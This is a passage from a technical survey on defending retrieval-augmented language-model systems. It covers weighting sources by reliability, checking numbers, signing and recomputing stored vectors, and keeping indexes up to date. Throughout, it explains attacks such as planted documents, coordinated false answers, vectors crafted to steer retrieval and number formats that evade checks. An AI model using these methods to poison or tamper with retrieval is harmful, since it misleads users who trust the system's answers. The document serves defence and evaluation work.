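2. The language model answers each question separately from each source's documents, or replies that it does not know.
3. The system groups answers with the same meaning and picks the group with the largest total weight.
4. For each source, it calculates w, the share of the source's answers that match the winning ones. The source's new weight is N × w − 1, where N is the number of sources.
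5. It repeats the vote with the new weights until they settle.

In one RA-RAG example, the question is when a television series returned. Two of six sources gave November 2018, one gave the correct date, November 2017, and three had no answer. A simple majority vote picks 2018. RA-RAG had estimated reliabilities of 0.26 and 0.32 for the two wrong sources and 0.89 for the correct one. The formula gives 2018 a weight of 0.56 + 0.92 = 1.48 and 2017 a weight of 4.34, so RA-RAG picks 2017.

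Answering from every source separately takes a lot of computation, so RA-RAG goes through the sources from most to least reliable and stops once it has found four with relevant information. With 1,000 simulated sources, this cut the text that GPT-4o-mini processed by 99.1%, while accuracy on Natural Questions fell only from 0.780 to 0.768.

Hwang and colleagues also tried the estimate on real people, using news search results as the other sources.

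| Source | Claims checked | Estimated reliability | Share actually true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politician A | 388 | 0.175 | 0.165 |
| Politician B | 104 | 0.539 | 0.606 |
| Breaking-news account on X | 244 | 0.660 | 0.738 |

The estimates ranked the three in the right order but rated the two more truthful sources too low, by 7 and 8 percentage points. Hwang and colleagues note that little other coverage existed for the account's recent posts, and that specialised subjects have the same problem. A source's past record also gives no protection if someone takes over its account, because the old weight applies until the next estimate.

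*ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) compares documents when a question is asked and needs no record of past performance. The system answers the question from each retrieved document separately. A second model, trained to detect contradictions, then compares every pair of answers, and the system keeps the largest set of documents whose answers do not contradict one another. If two sets are equally large, it keeps the one with higher-ranked documents. In the paper's example, documents 4 and 5 of five are corrupt, and the largest consistent sets are documents 1, 2 and 3 and documents 1, 2 and 5. The system passes only the first set to the answering model.

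Shen and colleagues prove that the method almost always excludes every planted document from a long enough list if at most a fifth of the retrieved documents are planted and the contradiction model rarely errs. The second condition is strict. With ten documents, two of them planted, the proof requires the model to flag a false contradiction between two genuine answers less than 6.25% of the time. With twenty documents, four of them planted, the limit drops to about 3%. The model they chose is right about 91% of the time on a standard test and 70% on a deliberately hard one. Those scores don't measure the same errors as the limits do, but they give no assurance that the model meets them.

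The proof also assumes that a planted document contradicts nearly all the genuine ones, which is doubtful for a narrow question. In the PoisonedRAG repeat by Bin Munir and colleagues, five of the fifty retrieved passages could be planted, well under a fifth. But if only three of the genuine passages address the question, the other genuine passages contradict neither group, and the largest consistent set includes the five planted passages and leaves out the three correct ones. An operator should count how many sources answer the question, since the number retrieved indicates little about how strongly they agree.

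### Copies that look like agreement

Agreement between sources is useful as evidence only if they reached their answers independently. Suppose three sources are each right 80% of the time on a yes-or-no question. Their majority is right 89.6% of the time if they err independently, but only 80% of the time, the same as one source alone, if two of them copied the third.

Schuster and colleagues found that repeating a claim from a less credible source could reverse language models' preference for the more credible source. They retrained models to ignore repetition, which reduced this bias by up to 79.2% and kept at least 72.5% of the original preferences. An operator who uses a commercial model usually can't retrain it this way, and so has to deal with repeated claims before they reach the prompt.

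*Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models* (2026) proposes sorting retrieved records into groups for each claim, so that the grouping determines how much influence the records have. The paper cites research in which duplicates and paraphrases improved the accuracy of answers only slightly, while diverse documents improved it much more. It also cites a test in which several paraphrases of one argument outweighed separate pieces of support for another.

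The grouping has to reflect a document's origin as well as its wording, because an attacker can easily reword one false claim five times. RA-RAG gives each source one vote, so five pages from a single website count once, but five websites with the same owner would still count five times. Operators can reduce this by noting in the provenance record which earlier document a text relies on. If a benefits office, a union newsletter and a news site all took the hotel cap from the travel office's page, the system should treat them as one source for that figure.

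RA-RAG is also vulnerable to coordinated false answers. It begins with an equal vote, so if most sources gave the same false answers to the test questions, they would win the first round and gain weight in the next. Hwang and colleagues report that RA-RAG performed far better than ordinary retrieval with up to seven of nine simulated sources unreliable, but that result would not carry over to seven sources that all gave the same false answers.

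### Checking the numbers

All the methods so far evaluate documents or sources. In the first version of RAGShield, Patil tried to find false statements by comparing whole documents. He claimed that if an insider changed a tax deduction from $15,000 to $15,500, the document's embedding would move far enough from the others on its topic for the system to detect the change.

The second version drops this claim. Patil measured 174 pairs of texts that differed in a number and found average cosine similarities of about 0.998 to 0.999. A page about the standard deduction has the same topic whatever amount it gives, so a copy with one changed number scores above the range that the first version's contradiction check flagged. The first version also counted any existing document with a similarity of 0.75 or more as support for a new one, so the genuine page would count as support for the false copy.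 The earlier success may have come from test documents that differed from the originals in more than a number.

The new version extracts the numbers. Hand-written patterns find each amount or rate in a document and link it to what it describes, such as the standard deduction for a single person. The system stores these pairs in a registry with their sources. When it retrieves a passage, it compares the passage's numbers with the registry. If a number is disputed, the system replaces the passage with one from the most trusted source that gives the agreed value. The registry also has a calendar of expected changes, so an amount that changes outside the usual season prompts a manual review.

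Patil generated 430 attacks from real IRS text, in a collection of 2,742 passages. The new checks caught all of them, while a defence that compared only embeddings missed 81.6%. On a separate set of 100 synthetic attacks, embedding-based defences missed 79 to 90%. Patil again wrote his own versions of the rival defences, but their failure is unsurprising given the similarity measurements. The new checks add about 8 milliseconds per question.

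He also tested eight questions with a small language model. The model got all eight wrong without the check and seven right with it. The eighth failed because the patterns treated $185.00 and $185 as different amounts.

That failure points to the main weakness, which is that an attacker who knows about the check can write numbers in a format the patterns miss. Patil tried to evade the patterns in 139 tests and succeeded in 30.9% of them. Spelling out the number, writing "$15.5K" or giving the amount as a percentage of last year's worked every time, while lookalike digits, corrections in a footnote, claims split across two sentences and phrases such as "increased by" never did. The 0% result therefore applies to attackers who write numbers in the usual format. The patterns are also specific to US government documents, so a hospital would need new ones for drug doses.

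The registry also needs accurate sources. With three sources behind each number, the system detected 83.3% of attacks when all three were correct, 87.5% when two were false, and 45.8% when all three were false. Detection probably stayed high with two false sources because any disagreement triggers an alert, whichever side is wrong. But if the system then inserts the majority's value, it replaces a correct number with a false one. An alert is safer than an automatic replacement unless one source has clear authority over the number.

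Many false statements contain no number, so a language model has to compare the claims. Bin Munir and colleagues added this kind of consistency check to their defence and tested it against an attacker who rewrote planted text to evade the other filters. On Natural Questions, attack success fell from 32.0% to 15.0%, and accuracy without an attack rose by 18 percentage points. The check added 16 to 19 seconds per question, which is too slow for most chat services.

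*Cordon-MAS* (2026) keeps the original documents away from the model that writes the answer. According to its prompts, that model receives only claims that earlier steps have certified and must state when they are insufficient. This prevents a persuasive passage from influencing the wording, but the defence then depends entirely on the certification.

A check on claims can also appear successful because it rejects most answers. In the LightRAG thesis, a model compared each sentence of the answer with the evidence cited for it. Every configuration with this check kept attack success low by refusing 69 to 80% of the questions under attack, and accuracy on the clean collection fell by up to 74 percentage points. In the main experiment, the check never found a contradiction, only sentences it could not confirm.

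### New and minority sources that are right

Each of these methods favours sources that are already established or in the majority, but a new or dissenting source is sometimes right. A laboratory may be the first to report a drug's side effect, or a member of the public may notice a misprint in an official table. Under RAGShield's formula with α = 1, an unsigned page that matches the question almost perfectly, at 0.95, scores 0.095 and would rank below a barely related passage from the US Code, at 0.10.

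Low scores can also become permanent. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon adjusted the weights after every question, using feedback that was always correct. After ten questions, the weight for government sources rose from 0.90 to 0.995. The weights for blogs, user posts and unknown sources did not change, because the system updates only sources that appear in the top five, and these never did. An operator could avoid this by regularly checking a sample of low-ranked documents by hand and raising the scores of sources that prove accurate.

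Voting has a similar effect on corrections. If the travel office raises the hotel cap to 180 euros while three other pages still give 150, the new cap is in the minority. ReliabilityRAG would drop it, and RA-RAG would count the change against the travel office. A rule that the travel office's page overrides the others on hotel caps would give the right answer. Dates would also help if the pages include them.

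When no source has clear authority, the safest response is to show the disagreement. Liang and colleagues suggest that the model should express uncertainty when sources of similar trust conflict. Most of the models that Schuster and colleagues tested usually chose one of the two conflicting values, although they had the option to reply that the question could not be answered and nothing in the prompt settled the matter. The operator therefore has to build the response into the system, for example by having it give both values with their issuers and send the conflict to the person responsible for the subject.

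## Checking that stored vectors match their text

The checks so far cover documents and their sources. But a search compares vectors, so a trustworthy document with the wrong vector can be missing from results where it belongs. Recomputing every vector at regular intervals usually changes nothing, so it is not a general remedy.

### What re-embedding does to an unchanged text

Given the same text and settings, an embedding model returns the same vector whenever it runs, apart from tiny rounding differences. Wang and colleagues (2025) tested this with three open models in *On The Reproducibility Limitations of RAG Systems*. Five runs with the same configuration gave identical vectors, and switching to a less precise number format changed them only slightly.

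A stored vector stops matching its text only if someone changes the vector or the text, and it stops being comparable with new queries only if the operator changes the embedding model. If none of these has changed, re-embedding reproduces the vector already in the index, however old it is.

This is why the planted page with the 500-euro hotel cap keeps its rank after re-embedding. Re-embedding does correct an altered vector, but the intruder may still have write access and could alter it again the next day.

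Search results can change over time even when every vector stays the same. Wang and colleagues ran 100 queries on an index of about 7,920 documents, added about 1,980 more and ran the queries again. On average, other documents replaced roughly a fifth of each query's original top fifty, and the rest stayed in the same order. An operator who blamed this on ageing vectors and re-embedded the collection would see no change in the results.

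### How a stored vector comes to be wrong

If the operator computes every vector from the text, someone who can only submit documents cannot alter a vector. Altering one requires write access to the index or control over the software that fills it.

Operators who accept vectors made elsewhere are more exposed. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis (2026), in *Signed but Steerable*, study small offline devices that receive text and ready-made vectors in signed update packages. The packages include the vectors because embedding is slow on such hardware. A Raspberry Pi 5 took about 29 minutes to embed 950 passages. The publisher's signature covers the vectors, but a dishonest publisher can sign a vector that has nothing to do with its text.

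*Can You Trust the Vectors in Your Vector Database?* (2026) describes an attack in which the attacker constructs harmful vectors first and writes text for them afterwards, so the text can be innocent enough to pass a content filter. Adding these vectors to the database severely impaired a RAG system, and reranking the results with a second model did little to help.

Filters that look for vectors in suspicious positions are unreliable. One flagged 98.3% of harmful vectors when the attacker built them from the full database, but only 13.5% when the attacker used a substitute dataset. Embedding each text again and comparing the result with the stored vector should work better. The attacker chose the harmful vectors without regard to their text, so the new vector would almost certainly differ from the stored one.

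### What the databases check

In May 2026, Wanger surveyed seven widely used systems (Qdrant, Pinecone, Weaviate, Milvus, Chroma, pgvector and FAISS), relying mainly on the vendors' documentation. None had a native check of vector integrity, an alarm for unusual incoming vectors or a signed record of a vector's origin.

Most of these systems can restrict access and encrypt connections, and several log who used the database, which helps keep intruders out. But if the indexing service updates the hotel policy's record, the log entry looks the same whether the new vector is right or wrong. The survey covers only built-in features, so operators may have added their own checks. Wanger also develops a remedy for this gap, which could bias the survey, but anyone can check it against the documentation.

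### Signing the vector together with its text

Wanger showed that someone with write access can hide data in stored vectors while searches continue to work normally. Wanger's remedy, VectorPin, gives each vector a signed record called a pin. The pin ties the text to that particular vector, whereas a document signature covers only the text.

The embedding service creates the pin as soon as it has computed the vector:

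1. It converts the text to a standard Unicode form and hashes it.
2. It writes the vector's components as bytes in a fixed order and number format, and hashes those.
3. It combines both hashes with the model's name, the number format, the number of components and the time.
4. It signs the whole record with its private key.

To verify a pin, software checks the signature, then hashes the stored text and vector again. Changing the last digit of one of a vector's 3,072 components produces a different hash, so the check needs no tolerance. VectorPin reports each kind of failure separately, which matters because they require different responses.

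| Result | What the verifier found | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown key | The verifier does not hold the signer's public key | An outsider signed the pin, or the verifier's key list is out of date |
| Invalid signature | The signature does not fit the record | Someone forged or edited the pin |
| Vector tampered | The stored vector has a different hash | Someone altered the vector, or the database changed its format |
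| Source mismatch | The stored text has a different hash | Someone edited the text without re-embedding it, or replaced it |
| Model mismatch | The pin names a different embedding model | A model migration is incomplete, or someone mixed vectors from two models |
| Shape mismatch | The vector has the wrong number of components | A program error, or a vector from another model |

A verifier can also check only the signature, which is faster but does not examine the stored vector. An operator who ran only this check at query time would miss a vector that had been altered while its pin stayed intact.

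VectorPin depends on an honest signer because it never embeds the text. If an insider with the signing key pairs the hotel policy's text with the vector of a page about parking, every check passes. Wanger acknowledges this and recommends separate controls on the steps before signing.

By default, a pin does not name the record it belongs to, so an attacker could copy an old hotel policy, with its vector and pin, from an archive into the current collection, and the copy would pass. Wanger reserves optional signed fields for the record, the collection and the customer. Operators should fill these in and have the verifier check that they match where it found the pin. An attacker can also delete a pin. The audit commands count vectors without pins separately from failed ones, so an operator who has pinned the whole collection should treat any missing pin as a failure.

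Verification is fast. Wanger's company, ThirdKey, gives indicative times on its *VectorPin* page of 35 microseconds to sign a 3,072-component vector on a laptop and 42 to 79 microseconds to verify it fully. At that rate, checking a million vectors takes less than a minute and a half, plus the time to read them. The software is still immature. Version 0.1.1 was an alpha release with no adapters for pgvector or FAISS. ThirdKey has since moved to a second, incompatible version of the protocol, whose library includes a legacy verifier for the older pins.

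### When the database returns a compressed vector

Hashes work only if the database returns exactly the bytes that the service signed, but many databases compress vectors to save memory. Scalar quantisation rounds each component to one of a small number of levels, such as 256 for an 8-bit format. Product quantisation cuts the vector into short pieces and replaces each piece with the index of the closest entry in a codebook, a list of typical pieces.

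Wanger stored 500 synthetic vectors in seven configurations and read them back. Qdrant with 8-bit compression returned the uncompressed originals because it keeps both versions. FAISS with product quantisation returned approximations, whose average cosine similarity to the originals was 0.76 or 0.88 depending on the degree of compression. A pin made before storage would fail for almost all of these approximations, even if nobody had tampered with them. The operator could instead sign the version that the database returns, but would then have to sign everything again whenever the codebook changed.

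The pin has another gap, which the Qdrant result does not reveal. The search computes distances from the compressed copy, but the pin covers the original. An intruder who could alter only the compressed copy could therefore change the search results without invalidating the pin.

A cosine of 1 also does not guarantee identical bytes. If a database rescales every vector to length 1 on arrival, the cosine is still 1 because the direction is unchanged, but the hash changes. Before adopting pins, an operator should store a few hundred vectors, read them back and compare the hashes.

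### Recomputing the vector

To catch a dishonest signer, the operator has to embed the text again and compare the result with the stored vector. This check also works for older collections without signatures. However, even without tampering, embedding the same text on different equipment rarely produces vectors that match to the last bit.

Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions affects the result. In the common 32-bit format, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0, because the format cannot represent 100,000,001 and rounds it down. Doing the subtraction first gives 1. An embedding model adds up long lists of numbers, and the order depends on the hardware, the software and how many texts it processes together.

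Feretzakis and Papaspyridis measured how much the components of a vector changed when the setup changed. In 32-bit arithmetic, the largest difference was about 0.0000001 when they changed the number of texts in a batch. In 16-bit arithmetic on a graphics processor, it was about 0.0001. With dynamic INT8, a faster method that uses 8-bit integers, it reached 0.03, because the software sets its rounding scale from all the texts in the batch. Repeated 32-bit runs with the same settings were identical, as Wang and colleagues also found, so the differences come from changes in the setup.

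The usual solution is for the verifier to accept a stored vector if its cosine similarity to the recomputed one is at least some threshold τ. But any threshold that allows for differences not caused by tampering also lets an attacker move a vector by the same amount.

### The margin law

Feretzakis and Papaspyridis show how to calculate what an attacker can do within a given tolerance. Suppose the vector of the correct passage is at 40° to a question and the closest wrong passage is at 43°, a margin of 3°. A tolerance of τ lets the attacker turn a vector by up to arccos τ, the angle whose cosine is τ. At τ = 0.99 this is 8.1°, so the attacker can bring the wrong passage to 34.9° and put it first. At τ = 0.999 it is 2.6°, so the attacker can bring the wrong passage only to 40.4°, which leaves it in second place.

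The margin law generalises this to a set of questions:

exposed share = share of questions with a margin below arccos τ

For five questions with margins of 0.5°, 1.8°, 3°, 6° and 12°, the law gives these results.

| Tolerance τ | Permitted angle | Exposed questions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99999 | 0.26° | None |
| 0.999 | 2.6° | Two (0.5° and 1.8°) |
| 0.99 | 8.1° | Four (all but 12°) |
| 0.95 | 18.2° | All five |

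A cosine similarity threshold of 0.99 still allows an angle of about 8° between the two vectors, because the cosine changes very slowly near 0°. For small angles, the largest permitted angle in radians is approximately √(2(1 − τ)), where τ is the threshold. Making 1 − τ ten times smaller therefore reduces the angle only by a factor of about 3.2.

The law assumes that the attacker moves only the wrong passage's vector. If the attacker can also turn the correct passage's vector away from the question, the permitted angle doubles. At τ = 0.999 it becomes 5.1°, which also exposes the question with a 3° margin.

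However, the law treats each question separately, so an attacker may not be able to exploit all the exposed questions with one altered index. The law also covers only questions whose correct passage ranks first before the index is altered. When the closest wrong passage has nearly the same content as the correct one, swapping them may do no harm.

An operator can calculate the exposed share without running an attack. The calculation requires vectors that match their text and a reference query set, which already provides typical questions with known correct passages.

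### How much common tolerances expose

Feretzakis and Papaspyridis applied the law to five public collections with two embedding models, BGE-M3 and the smaller MiniLM. The table shows BGE-M3's results on 3,648 questions about 950 passages from SQuAD, a standard reading-comprehension set. In the last column, the attacker knows other questions about the same passage but not the exact wording of the user's question.

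| Tolerance τ | Permitted angle | Exposed, wording known | Exposed, wording unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99999976 | 0.04° | 0.49% | 0.05% |
| 0.99999 | 0.26° | 2.2% | 0.5% |
| 0.999 | 2.56° | 24.6% | 4.5% |
| 0.99 | 8.11° | 74.9% | 21.7% |
| 0.904 | 25.31° | 100% | 81.2% |

The tightest tolerance in the table equals the largest difference measured between 32-bit computations on an Intel-type processor and on the Raspberry Pi's processor. At that tolerance, between 0 and 5.5% of questions were exposed across the five collections. The highest figure came from ArguAna, a collection of arguments. For 18 of its 23 exposed questions, the competing document had the same text as the correct one, so a swap would do no harm. Without exact duplicates, no collection had more than 1.2% of its questions exposed.

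Dynamic INT8 produced the loosest tolerance. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis embedded 1,745 pieces of text with MiniLM in both INT8 and 32-bit arithmetic and set the threshold to accept 99.9% of the honest INT8 vectors. The resulting threshold, 0.904, left 98 to 100% of questions exposed. An operator who embeds documents in one format and audits them in the other would need a threshold about this loose to avoid false alarms, and the audit would then offer almost no protection. Auditing with the same number format and settings that produced the vectors avoids this problem. The 0.904 threshold applies to one model and one software configuration, and for BGE-M3 it only illustrates what such a loose tolerance would permit.

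Compression causes the same problem, because the decompressed vector differs from the original even if nobody has tampered with it. The next table gives the tolerance needed to accept every untampered vector, and the share of questions exposed as a result, across the five collections and both models.

| Storage format | Largest honest difference | Exposed questions |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit numbers | 0.03° | 0–5.2% |
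| 8-bit scalar quantisation | 0.35–0.56° | 2–14.5% |
| 4-bit scalar quantisation | 5.8–9.6° | 55–89% |
| Product quantisation | 23–40° | 99.7–100% |
| One bit per component | 41–47° | 100% |

These percentages are for an ideal attacker. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis also attacked a product-quantised FAISS index of 57,638 financial documents. For each of 60 questions, they took an irrelevant document ranked between 11th and 60th and changed its compressed vector to raise its score. All 60 altered vectors passed the tolerance check, and the irrelevant document ranked first for 25% of the questions. The true risk is higher than 25%, because the attack used a simple search for good changes and could choose only from existing codebook entries.

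To measure the effect on answers, they ran a language model with 3 billion parameters on the Raspberry Pi and asked it 100 questions whose answers were in its documents. They added a note stating that the requested information was not in the collection, and gave it a vector close to that of each question. At the 0.904 threshold, the note reached the model for 94% of the questions. The share of correct answers fell from 0.75 to 0.39, and refusals rose from 0.13 to 0.50. The share of wrong answers hardly changed, so the attack mainly made the system withhold information. A larger model might be less likely to rely on the note.

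With τ = 0.999, the note got through for only 2% of the questions, and the model still answered 74% of them correctly. Turning a vector by 2.6° is usually not enough to bring an unrelated text into the results, but it can swap two passages on the same subject. The tolerance therefore matters most in collections with many similar documents, such as successive editions of a policy.

Both researchers work for securagen.ai, a company that develops commercial software in this area and funded the study. They released their code and data, so others can check the results.

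### Comparing codes instead of vectors

For compressed indexes, Feretzakis and Papaspyridis propose comparing the codes that the database stores, which are rounded levels or codebook numbers. The verifier embeds the text, compresses the result in the same way and checks whether the codes match the stored ones.

This works because small numerical differences usually disappear in the rounding. Suppose the permitted levels are 0.20, 0.21, 0.22 and so on. If one computer calculates a component as 0.2034000 and another as 0.2034001, both round it to 0.20. An attacker has to change at least one code to turn the vector, and the comparison reveals that change.

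An honest publisher could round a value close to the boundary, such as 0.2050000, to either 0.20 or 0.21. The verifier marks such a component as ambiguous based on its own calculation and accepts either code. It then overwrites the stored code with its own, so a dishonest publisher gains nothing by choosing one code over the other.

Requiring identical codes without this exception would cause too many false alarms in the 8-bit format, because only about 91% of honest BGE-M3 vectors and 99% of honest MiniLM vectors matched exactly. When the verifier treated values within 0.000003 of a boundary as ambiguous for BGE-M3, or within 0.0000003 for MiniLM, it accepted every honest vector in the samples. These widths come from three hardware platforms, so an operator with other equipment has to measure the differences again.

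The method also caught all 60 altered vectors in the FAISS attack. Coarse formats such as product quantisation make a tolerance check almost worthless, but they are the easiest to verify by comparing codes, because their rounding absorbs nearly all the numerical noise.

An index of uncompressed vectors has no codes to compare, so the operator can check each stored vector against a recomputed one using a tight tolerance. Replacing every accepted vector with the recomputed one then removes any small change an attacker made within the tolerance. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis point out that the comparison has to come first, because replacement alone would hide the tampering. When a vector fails the comparison, the operator should save it, along with its record number and the account that wrote it, before overwriting anything.

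Recomputation is only as reliable as the settings it uses. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis recommend a signed record of the model version, how the software splits and shortens the text, and the codebook's hash. The party under examination must not supply the codebook, because it could design one that makes false codes look right. An operator who uses a hosted embedding service cannot control its hardware, but can embed the same few hundred texts on different days to see how much the results vary.

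Checking the vectors does not cover the whole index. Many databases link neighbouring vectors in a graph and follow the links during a search, and an intruder could cut the links that lead to a document. Recomputing vectors cannot verify the links, because the text alone does not determine them, but the operator can rebuild the graph from verified vectors.

### Cost and timing

Recomputing the vectors takes as much work as embedding the collection again. On an Apple laptop's graphics processor, Feretzakis and Papaspyridis needed 106 seconds for 57,638 documents with MiniLM, and 462 seconds for 5,000 documents with BGE-M3. At those rates, a million documents would take about half an hour with MiniLM and 26 hours with BGE-M3. On the Raspberry Pi, verifying eight vectors a second slowed the language model by 23 to 31%, so small devices should run the check when nobody is asking questions.

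Checking a random sample takes less compute than checking every vector but is unlikely to find a targeted attack. If an operator recomputes 1% of the vectors each night and an intruder has altered one, the operator has a 1% chance of finding it on a given night. With 100 altered vectors, the chance of finding at least one rises to 63%, but an attacker who wants to hide a single policy doesn't need to alter that many.

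Recomputation and signatures work better when they are used at different times. The operator recomputes each vector once, before it enters the index, and has the verifier sign the result. The recomputation catches a dishonest publisher. A nightly check of the signatures then catches later changes with a small fraction of the computation, provided that people with write access to the index cannot reach the verifier's key. For a compressed index, the signature has to cover the codes that the search uses. The operator then needs to repeat the full recomputation only if they suspect that someone has misused the key or the verifier.

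## Re-embedding after documents change

Even a vector that passed every check becomes stale when someone edits its source text. The operator needs a routine that finds each edit, embeds the new text and removes the old vector, without re-embedding the rest of the collection.

### From an edit to an updated index

Suppose the travel office rewrites part of its hotel policy. Seven steps bring the index up to date:

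1. Detect the change, either from a message that the source system sends or through a scheduled job.
2. Extract and clean the new text, hash it, and compare the hash with the one stored for the document. If they match, stop.
3. Cut the new text into chunks with the same software and settings as before.
4. Hash each chunk and compare it with the document's existing chunks. Keep the vectors of chunks that match and embed the rest.
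5. Add the new chunks to the index, then delete the old chunks that the document no longer contains.
6. Update the provenance record with the new hash, the version and the time of indexing, and sign the new vectors if the system uses signatures.
7. Search the index to confirm that the new chunks are there and the old ones are gone.

The software should save a changed document's new hash only after it has updated the index. If it saves the hash first and crashes before updating the index, the next run will find matching hashes and skip the document. The document's vectors will then stay stale until someone edits it again.

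The chunk hashes have to cover exactly what the embedding model receives. Some systems put the document's title and date in front of every chunk. A new date then changes every chunk, so the system has to re-embed them all.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a simpler routine, which deletes all of a document's chunks, splits the new text into chunks and embeds them all. No old fragments can remain, but the system re-embeds unchanged chunks, and the policy is missing from searches until the new chunks are added. Singh and Weems (2026), in *Structure-Exploiting Hierarchical Retrieval for Long Narrative Documents*, instead keep the old chunks, mark the current ones as the latest, and filter every search on that mark. This preserves the history, but a search that omits the filter can return the old hotel cap.

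The last step is necessary because the database that tracks indexed documents may not match the vector index. In a forum post titled *Record_Manager vectorStore*, a developer reports that the database showed an update correctly while the index still held the old documents. Operators can copy a test that Mukkuzhi, Uwayisenga and colleagues (2026) used in *Ghost Echoes*. They found a query that returned a record first, deleted the record by its identifier, waited a few seconds on the systems that delete with a delay, and ran the query again. The record was absent from the top forty results in all 270 trials on five database systems.

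### Events, schedules and rebuilds

Operators can start the routine in several ways, and the choice determines how long an edit waits and which changes never reach the index.

| Method | Text it embeds | Delay | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event-driven: the source sends a message after each change | Changed text | Seconds to minutes | A message gets lost, or the source sends none for deletions |
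| Scheduled incremental: a job fetches documents changed since its last run | Changed text | Up to one interval | The job misses deletions, and edits that do not update the modification date |
| Full crawl: a job fetches every document and compares hashes | Changed text | Up to one interval, usually a longer one | An incomplete crawl deletes good documents |
| Full rebuild: the system embeds everything into a new index | All text | Hours, plus the wait for the next rebuild | The new index lacks edits made during the rebuild |

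A product's limits can determine how changed documents are re-indexed. According to Microsoft's *Index data from Azure SQL Database*, the indexer in its Azure search service can run no more than once every five minutes, and Microsoft recommends sending changed rows directly to the index if they must appear sooner.

An operator can fully rebuild an index without interrupting searches. Microsoft's *Update or rebuild an index in Azure AI Search* recommends an alias, a name that applications use in place of the index's own name. The operator builds the new index beside the old one, then switches the alias to the new one. The operator also has to repeat in the new index any edits made only to the old one in the meantime.

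### Deletions that never arrive

Incremental jobs can easily miss deleted documents. Many jobs store the latest modification date from the previous run, called a high-water mark, and fetch every document with a later date. A deleted document no longer has a modification date, so the job doesn't fetch it and its chunks stay in the index.

In an example from the documentation of Flowise, a tool for building RAG systems, an index holds two documents, "Cat" and "Dog". Someone changes "Cat" to "Cats" and deletes "Dog". After an incremental update, the index contains "Cats" but also still contains "Dog". Two of the clean-up modes in LangChain, a widely used programming library, likewise replace the chunks of edited documents but leave those of deleted ones. Only LangChain's full mode removes the chunks of deleted documents.

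Full mode has the opposite weakness, because it deletes every indexed document that is absent from the current run. LangChain warns that it will wrongly delete documents if the loader returns only part of the collection. Glean, which sells workplace search, likewise states in *Indexing modes* that an incomplete full crawl is never safe. For instance, if the travel office's server is down during the crawl, all the office's policies could disappear from the index.

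Another solution is soft deletion, in which the owner marks a document as deleted, waits until the indexer has removed it from the index, and then deletes the file. Microsoft's *Change and delete detection using indexers for Azure Storage* says this policy has to be in place from the indexer's first run. Documents deleted before the operator adds the policy stay in the index, even if the operator then resets the indexer.

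In a system with several indexes, a deletion in one may also fail to reach the others. Greentree, in *Document not deleted when Blob is removed using Indexers*, describes a set-up in which one Azure indexer cut documents into chunks and another indexed the chunks. When someone removed a file, its entry disappeared from the first index, but its chunks stayed in the final one. The system can still retrieve such orphaned chunks even though their source document is gone.

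An operator can combine frequent incremental updates with a weekly job that compares document identifiers. The job lists every document in the source and the parent document of every chunk in the final index, then deletes chunks whose parent is no longer in the source. This requires no embedding. The job should stop and alert someone if it is about to delete chunks from an unusually large number of documents, because the source list is probably incomplete.

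Deleted vectors can remain in the database's files even when searches no longer return them. *Ghost Vectors* (2026) recovered patients' surnames from such files after the records had been deleted. The leftover vectors do not affect the system's answers, but an operator who has to erase personal data needs to rebuild the index and delete old copies of it.

Mukkuzhi and colleagues go further and claim that a deleted record continues to influence searches, because the top five results for its query changed after the deletion. But removing a first-ranked record always changes the top five. A complete rebuild, which leaves no trace of the record in the index, produced exactly the same change, so their result doesn't justify rebuilding after routine deletions.

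### From an edit to a changed result

Some edits make no difference to search results, so an operator with limited computing capacity might postpone re-embedding after them. *Which Code Changes Need Re-embedding?* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examines how well a system can identify such edits. Its benchmark, CIPBench, follows 2,366 functions in ten open-source code repositories through 8,936 updates. The queries come from issues, where developers report bugs or request features, and the correct results are the functions linked to each issue. A method has to decide which functions to re-embed before it computes any new vectors.

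Zhao and colleagues trace each change in three stages: the edit, the movement of the vector, and the effect on search results. They measure movement as

δ = 1 − cos(vector of the first version, vector of the last version)

An edit affects results if it changes which correct functions appear in the top ten for at least one query. Reordering within the top ten does not count.

Larger edits generally moved vectors further. In the cobra repository, edits to a function's signature, which states its inputs and outputs, moved the median vector about 85 times as far as minor edits did. But in aiohttp, the vectors for 28 of the 43 functions with signature edits had not moved at all, because developers had added type labels and later removed them.

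How a change in a chunk's similarity score affects its rank depends on the scores of competing chunks. Suppose the tenth and eleventh chunks for a question have similarities of 0.701 and 0.700. An edit that lowers the tenth chunk's score by 0.002 pushes it out of the top ten. But a chunk in first place at 0.90, with the next at 0.75, could lose 0.10 and stay first.

In the flask repository, edits to the built-in descriptions of five functions moved their embeddings by a median δ of 0.024 and changed no results. Another edit had a smaller δ of 0.019, but its query lost half the correct functions it had previously found. Across the ten repositories, of the functions that moved further than the median and already appeared in the top ten for at least three queries, 23 to 56% affected results. Seven repositories had functions that moved little and appeared in the top ten for no query, and in six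 of those repositories none of these functions affected results.

Small edits can also add up. Four edits to one flask function produced a total δ of 0.177, although no single edit exceeded 0.112. After the fourth, the function no longer appeared in the results for its query. A rule that skips re-embedding after small edits should therefore compare the new text with the last embedded version, because comparing it only with the previous version can miss a large change made in small steps.

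### Which changed text to embed first

Zhao and colleagues then let each method re-embed only part of the collection. They counted the queries whose Recall@10 was at least 0.1 lower than after re-embedding everything. The table shows the average share of such queries across the repositories.

| Functions re-embedded first | 30% re-embedded | 50% re-embedded |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 7.3% | 5.5% |
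| Most recently changed | 7.6% | 6.1% |
| Most often in search results | 6.0% | 4.3% |
| Most substantive edits | 4.0% | 3.1% |
| Largest vector movement (requires the new vectors) | 3.1% | 1.9% |

Choosing the most recently changed functions was no better than choosing at random. Counting edits that change a function's signature or working code was the best practical method.

Adding three more signals to the edit count did not help. These were whether a function had any substantive edit, how often it appeared in search results, and how similar it was to its nearest neighbour. The share of harmed queries was the same as with edit counts alone in 12 of 20 comparisons, and on average it was 0.3 percentage points higher. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the two methods are equivalent to within one percentage point, which is a fairly wide margin when the average share of harmed queries with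 edit counts alone is 3 to 4%. The four signals were also not all independent, since a function has a substantive edit exactly when its edit count is at least one.

The count is the number of substantive edits made since the indexed version and therefore not reflected in the stored vector. An operator can keep a counter for each chunk and reset it after re-embedding.

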